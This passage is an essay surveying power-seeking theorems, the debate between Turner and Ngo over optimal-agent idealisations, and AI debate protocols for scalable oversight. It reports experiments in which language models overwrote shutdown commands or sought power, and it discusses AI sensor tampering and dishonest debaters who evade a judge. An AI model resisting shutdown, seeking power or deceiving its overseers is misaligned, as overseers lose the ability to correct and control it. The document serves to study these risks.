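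Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that keeps running can settle into many others. Patient optimal agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of endings. Turning away is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

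The count weights every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner had extended his pattern from tiny models to a large class of finite ones, much as Pólya went from a rectangle to a box. But his agents were still optimal, and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo disputed this idealisation. Learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal.

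In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the argument doesn't require an optimal agent. Swapping A and C worked because it changed the agent's decision, and it would also change the decisions of many agents that are far from optimal. They call this property retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from A to the pair {C, D} if some swap of the values makes it choose C or D whenever it would otherwise have chosen A.

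An agent that always picks the *worst* ending goes to A only if A has the lowest value, which is true in two of the six arrangements, so it goes to B in the other four. An agent that ignores the values and picks one of the three endings at random goes to B two thirds of the time. An agent that always goes to A, whatever the values, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also settled whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper had left open. If n different swaps each redirect the agent away from A, and they never produce the same arrangement twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the alternatives as favour A. In the small model, one can swap A with C or D, so n = 2, which matches the count of four to two.

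The tendency to stay alive appears only if an agent's values are attached to what happens later, rather than to its immediate actions. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. An agent that picks its first action by the value attached to each one will, for most values, choose one of the other four over climbing down the ladder, even if climbing down is the only way to survive. Turner and Tadepalli therefore considered an agent that attaches values to the screens it could see at step 1,000 and picks the highest-valued one. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so for most values this agent leaves the room.

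Turner and Tadepalli then turned to learning algorithms. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could redirect it to anything outside. Suppose another algorithm can explore the first three rooms to the right and earns points for the items it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword further on, so swapping the two values sends it out to get the sword. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people can direct a useful algorithm at many different tasks. On this view, resisting shutdown was too complicated for the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 to learn, but more capable agents might do it.

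The new theorem doesn't require a finite environment or an agent that sees everything, since it only involves counting arrangements of the values. But Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply it to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent sees only in part, as is arguably true of the real world.

### What training adds

Nobody has shown that training large neural networks meets the theorem's conditions. To apply the theorem, we would need to know that rearranging the rewards used in training would redirect what the trained network does, including whether it seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that it would, by analogy with a person whose priorities would change if someone altered their brain's reward circuitry, but they call this speculation.

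Another problem is that the reward function in the 2021 theorem represents what the agent tries to get. In training, reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters, and the resulting network may not try to get reward at all. Turner later said the first paper makes this mistake very strongly and the second less so. He added disclaimers to the first, and a footnote in the second warns that a trained agent may not maximise reward in new situations.

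In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to close part of this gap. They assume that the agent learns a goal that fits its behaviour in training, but not necessarily the one its designers rewarded. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

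Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the values of these new states, so we can swap them freely and the goal will still fit the training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it could keep returning to, then at least n out of every n + 1 goals that favour one choice over the other lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is at least 90%.

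This is closer to real training than anything in Turner's papers, but it assumes the agent picks its goal at random from all those that fit. Real training might strongly favour some of them, such as goals that treat new situations like familiar ones. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

### Whether the theorems support the case for existential risk

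The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if the theorems are correct, they don't establish what arguments for existential risk require, which is that agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Power could help agents achieve their goals without making them likely to pursue it that far. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

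Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Avoiding shutdown doesn't imply this, since an agent could do it in order to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow argues, however, that disempowering people could remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

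Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If four such states replace A in the small model, four of the six possible endings are in Dreamland, so the agent should go there two thirds of the time. If this would work on a real agent, the danger has an easy fix. If it wouldn't, because the agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown is weakened too.

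I think this objection, as it stands, shows that the theorems need a good account of which states count as different.

If a modeller splits one outcome into four, it gets four chances to be the best, whether or not the agent cares about the differences among the four. In reply to an earlier critic of his definition of power, Turner accepted that the results depend partly on modelling choices but argued that they hold under many reasonable ones.

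Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose A is shutdown, and an agent has the values A = 3, C = 2 and D = 1. It will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it keep running, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three quarters of the rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

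This objection is the most damaging because it challenges the step from "most reward functions" to "probably". Thorstad goes further and expects capable systems to learn decent values from imperfect training. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it acts on its own. Krakovna and Kramar's result is relevant to the objection because they consider only goals that fit the training. But they choose among those goals at random, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad rejects.

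The best reply is Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which answers an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In that version, Thorstad also objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to seek power, but defends part of the claim in a different framework. His agents make choices in a decision tree and care only about the final outcome, so he doesn't need rewards at each step.

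Tarsney starts with cases where one position offers everything that another offers and more. An agent whose goals we know nothing about is then more likely to choose the position with more options. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a running agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. This argument doesn't rely on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't defeat it. An agent loses nothing by staying out of Dreamland for now if it can still enter later.

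Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a good result for certain instead of 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice.

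The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find this attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without such power or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. In a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for that much control, Tarsney thinks that we may learn little from instrumental convergence.

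He doesn't claim to have answered the objection about values. He gives his agents random goals to represent our ignorance, and says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. His reply therefore restores a link between power and most *possible* goals, but leaves open which goals training produces.

Experiments on current models address that question more directly. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave language models system administration tasks and used another language model to judge the results. The judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks. Correcting for its mistakes lowered the rate but still left 40 cases. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models were told to shut down while working through maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. How often models seek power evidently depends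 on the situation. The low rate in *SysAdmin* comes from tasks that offer nothing close to absolute power, so it doesn't test the case in which Tarsney expects the strongest tendency.

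## When an easier problem misleads

*Problem relaxation as a tactic* advises that a simplified problem be well posed and keep some of the difficulty. Such a problem can still mislead if it is about something other than what the researcher wanted to understand. Richard Ngo made this complaint about Turner's study of optimal agents. Turner resisted it at first and later agreed.

### Spherical cows and cheat sheets

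In a 2020 comment thread, Turner and Ngo argued over Turner's claim that most reward functions lead to agents that pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. He thought a highly intelligent planner that has no goals yet, and then trains on a random reward function, would probably pursue those means. A neural network that starts from random weights would more likely get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

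Ngo went further and called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. If we judge humans by reproductive success, the optimal policy is the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person with that brain would be born knowing vast amounts of information. Thinking about such a person doesn't help predict what actual people do.

Turner defended himself by calling power-seeking in optimal agents "a relaxed problem" and a first step towards a theory of realistic agents. In his parody of the dispute, he explains how spherical cows roll downhill, and Ngo objects that real cows aren't spheres. Turner thought that someone who starts with the sphere and then asks which differences from real cows matter will do better than someone who refuses to think about spheres.

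Ngo answered that being simple and abstract doesn't make a model useful. He said some models, such as behaviourism, leave the people who study them with a worse understanding than before. He argued that AIXI is brute-force search, which differs from intelligence and looks the same only when computing power is infinite. Similarly, a table of the best action in every state is a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. In his version of the cow example, Turner can't model the cow as a sphere without making it infinitely heavy. The cow then only seems to roll downhill, when in fact the bottom of the hill is falling into a black hole.

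Turner agreed that one can reason badly from optimal agents. If some very convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, the optimal policy for most goals is to perform it, but a real agent would never find it. He thought shutdown was different because even people can see that most goals go better if the agent keeps running, so a smarter agent would see it too. Similarly, he could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves, even though he couldn't predict how Kasparov would open the game. This is a better argument than the one about the cow, but it works because the advantage of staying on is easy to notice, so it no longer needs the optimal policy.

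Ngo also doubted that the goals an agent learns resemble randomly chosen reward functions. Training might easily produce agents that follow rules and only rarely produce ones that plan for outcomes.

Turner later added a note to the thread saying he now thought Ngo had been right about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful. He still finds the power-seeking theorems interesting, but as results about the goals an agent uses in its internal planning.

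The logic of relaxation never supported Turner's original defence. A relaxed problem is no harder than the original when the task is to *find* something, and Pólya's square was among the solutions to his easier problem. But Turner wanted to predict what real agents do, and assuming optimality makes the mathematics easier by adding a condition that real agents don't meet.

For example, suppose an agent can end up in a state worth 0.80 or in one worth 0.79. An optimal agent always chooses 0.80, while an agent that only has to come within 0.05 of the best result could choose either. Whatever is true of all these nearly optimal agents is also true of the optimal one, but what is true of the optimal agent may not be true of the others. Turner had told Ngo that optimal behaviour is strictly easier to theorise about than nearly optimal behaviour. Even if it is, results about optimal behaviour don't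 automatically carry over to nearly optimal behaviour. The later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli avoids this problem because it drops the condition that the agent be optimal and requires only that it be retargetable.

### Searching every plan

In a 2022 essay, Turner and Garrett Baker cited Ngo's remark about brute-force search and applied his criticism to AIXI. They argued that having an agent search every plan for the one with the highest score creates a difficulty of its own, even though it seems to relax the problem of understanding agents because nobody has to explain how a real agent decides which plans to think about.

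Any method of scoring plans makes mistakes. Someone who picks the highest score out of many is partly selecting for mistakes in a plan's favour, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. This does little harm to a person choosing between three research projects. If one plan in a million scores far higher than it should, someone who considers ten plans will almost certainly never see one. But an agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 plans. About 10^14 of them will be overrated this badly, and an exhaustive search will find them.

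One of Turner's examples is an AI that should produce diamonds. Enhanced humans score each plan by spending 5,000 years working out how many diamonds it would yield. One of the possible plans damages their thinking and gets them to report an enormous number. Shannon's exhaustive search didn't have this problem, because the rules of chess score every finished game correctly.

Turner found that simple goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, were no safer than complex ones. He took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the agent's design. He illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would *rate* as working hard, so as he gets cleverer he finds ways to trick her. The other wants to work hard and has no reason to trick her.

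Nobody has shown that capable AI systems will be like the second child. The essay also accepts that the curse comes in degrees, so a real system that searches hard for high scores would face a milder version. Exhaustive search exaggerates a real danger, and a researcher who studies only that case may conclude that no design can escape it.

### Is a diamond maximiser an easier problem?

Some alignment researchers suggest first working out how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Soares (2022) considers this easier than the real problem because such an AI wouldn't have to accept correction from people, and because diamond is only carbon atoms in a particular lattice. He also thinks researchers have basically no idea how to do it, and that a solution would be an enormous advance.

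Turner used to see the diamond problem as a good relaxation too. It left out the complexity of human values and kept the question of how to make an AI care about something in the outside world rather than its own sensor readings. He changed his mind in 2022, in a post based on a habit he had picked up from his fellow researcher Quintin Pope of asking how humans deal with the alignment problem at hand. People who start from the diamond problem soon ask how a variant of AIXI could recognise diamonds in its models of the world. Turner saw little evidence that this question has a neat answer, or that the answer would apply to the systems people will build. But some humans do care about diamonds, so some process must have made them care. He expects the first general AI to form its values in a way much closer to that process than to anything in AIXI.

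Some readers disagreed. One knew nobody who values diamonds for their chemical structure and thought marketing explained most of their appeal. Another thought that a technique for making an AIXI-like agent value diamonds could well be adapted to other designs. Turner added that there might be good reasons to study such agents, but the original proposal hadn't given enough of them.

Whether the diamond problem is a relaxation depends on what counts as solving alignment. If the solution must be a general method for giving an AI any chosen goal, the diamond problem can't be harder, because the method would also work for diamonds. But a narrower solution, such as a way of training an AI among people so that it comes to care about them, could solve alignment without showing anyone how to build a diamond maximiser. The diamond problem would then replace one demand with another, and researchers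 could spend years on difficulties that the original problem doesn't have.

### What unlimited computing power can hide

Wentworth assumes unlimited computing power to find the hard parts of alignment. Computing power and data are growing fast, so he considers a problem easy if more of them would solve it. He then asks what would still go wrong if an AI could predict as well as possible.

A commenter replied that some failures seem to arise only with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI, considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Some researchers worry that a few of these programs would contain agents that try to manipulate the predictions. No real system goes through every program, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice. Wentworth agreed that a failure of one unbounded algorithm doesn't make a problem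 hard. He considers a problem potentially hard only if nobody knows *any* way to solve it with unlimited resources.

A correct unbounded solution can also teach very little. In reply to Yudkowsky's chess example, another commenter pointed out that a computer can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. For 20 items, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A practical method, which sorts short pieces and merges them, needs fewer than 70 comparisons and looks nothing like the wasteful one. The commenter still considered the wasteful program a big step up from having no program. It shows that the programmer knows what "sorted" means, but not how to sort quickly.

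In another discussion, a researcher said that the unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones, a condition that separates chess from sorting. Shannon's search meets it, since a program that looks only a few moves ahead still gets a rough answer. Sorting a list by trying every order doesn't, because a program that stops halfway has no useful result unless it has found the sorted list by luck. The condition doesn't answer Ngo's complaint about AIXI, because the researcher's list of acceptable methods included Solomonoff induction, and an idealisation can have good approximations and still be a poor model of the systems people build.

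### Avoiding the hard part

Soares discussed the diamond problem in a review of about a dozen research plans, and concluded that most of them miss the hard part of alignment or assume it away. He thinks the hard part is the "sharp left turn", his term for when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that anyone who could keep a system truthful through such a change would already have solved the hard part. He predicted "death by problem not assailed". He also admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and he hadn't checked his account with most of the people behind them.

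Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, considered the sharp left turn too vague to work on. His group describes specific ways an AI might gain abilities, such as searching for plans internally or choosing how to think, and checks whether a proposed safety method would keep up. Some of these caused real problems, but he saw none that ruled out the group's approach. A commenter objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hard part. Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean formal. He wanted examples of the difficulty and of the approaches it defeats, and he hadn't seen any for the sharp left turn.

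In December 2024, Wentworth made a harsher version of the charge in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Carol, one of his fictional researchers, is studying how to find out what an AI knows when she realises that an AI could tamper with its sensors so thoroughly that nobody would detect a problem. For a moment she wonders how to do without reliable sensors, but she can't see where to begin, so she turns back to something easier. She may then add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it.

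From the outside, Carol looks like someone following Turner's advice. Instead of trying to prove that most researchers are like her, Wentworth refers doubters to other posts. One reviewer later replied that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another found his account of flinching insightful but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity.

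How Carol treats her assumption later matters more than her having made it. If she says exactly what it removed, others can look for the failures it hides and try to do without it. Another of Wentworth's fictional researchers works on debate between AI systems and has only toy results. Real researchers working on the theory of debate, though, did later restore a constraint.

### Debate with limited computing power

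In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge. For their theorem, they replaced the human with a fast algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that, with the right judge and perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. The researchers called such arguments "analogies only" and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

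One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many are in each half, so she says 95 below 500 and 75 above. Bob points out that the count for the upper half is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in turn. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. But in every round Bob has to know which count is wrong, and for very large numbers this would take an enormous amount of computation.

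In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what can go wrong if Bob, the honest debater, doesn't have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that it isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To show which of these claims is false, Bob would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer. Alice therefore gets away with a claim that both of them know is false. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had also come up in experiments. Assuming unlimited computing power had hidden the problem, because an honest debater with that much power could find any flaw.

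*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restored the limit on computation for the honest debater but left the dishonest one unlimited. In one version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

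The proof assumes that there is an argument a person could check in full, given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. If human judgements vary at random, the conclusion also mustn't depend too heavily on small changes in their probabilities. A slight shift may change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, and the number of judgements needed grows with K². Writing everything out also gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, that debaters could go straight to the disputed point.

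Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to split up claims again. Bob now gives a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to pick one that he got wrong and say whether his estimate was too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, so Alice gains very little whichever one she picks.

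They proved that an honest Alice can succeed against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in these claims rarely change the conclusion. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can limit her average reward, even if her argument is unstable. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

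*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the guarantee so that it holds for every question rather than only on average. It also made honesty the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In the paper's protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on a few of its parts. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that part.

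For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a topic support some claim, and concludes that most of them do. If she's wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't. If she had said 50, a single wrong paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would object that her argument was too sensitive. With three levels of claims like the first, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 300 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it, whereas checking every part would take nearly a million judgements.

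Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it can learn how human judges decide only by asking them questions. Mathematical proofs remain a poor fit, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) returns to the original assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. It shows that the judge has to read very little of a debate, since the number of bits read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is a reasonable use of the relaxed model, but the result doesn't show that debaters with limited computing power could produce such a debate.

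Even the newer theorems assume that human judges answer the small questions reliably, though real people make systematic mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should focus on learning. A proof that an honest strategy wins doesn't show that training will find that strategy, and it doesn't address Soares's worry about a system whose abilities later outgrow its training.
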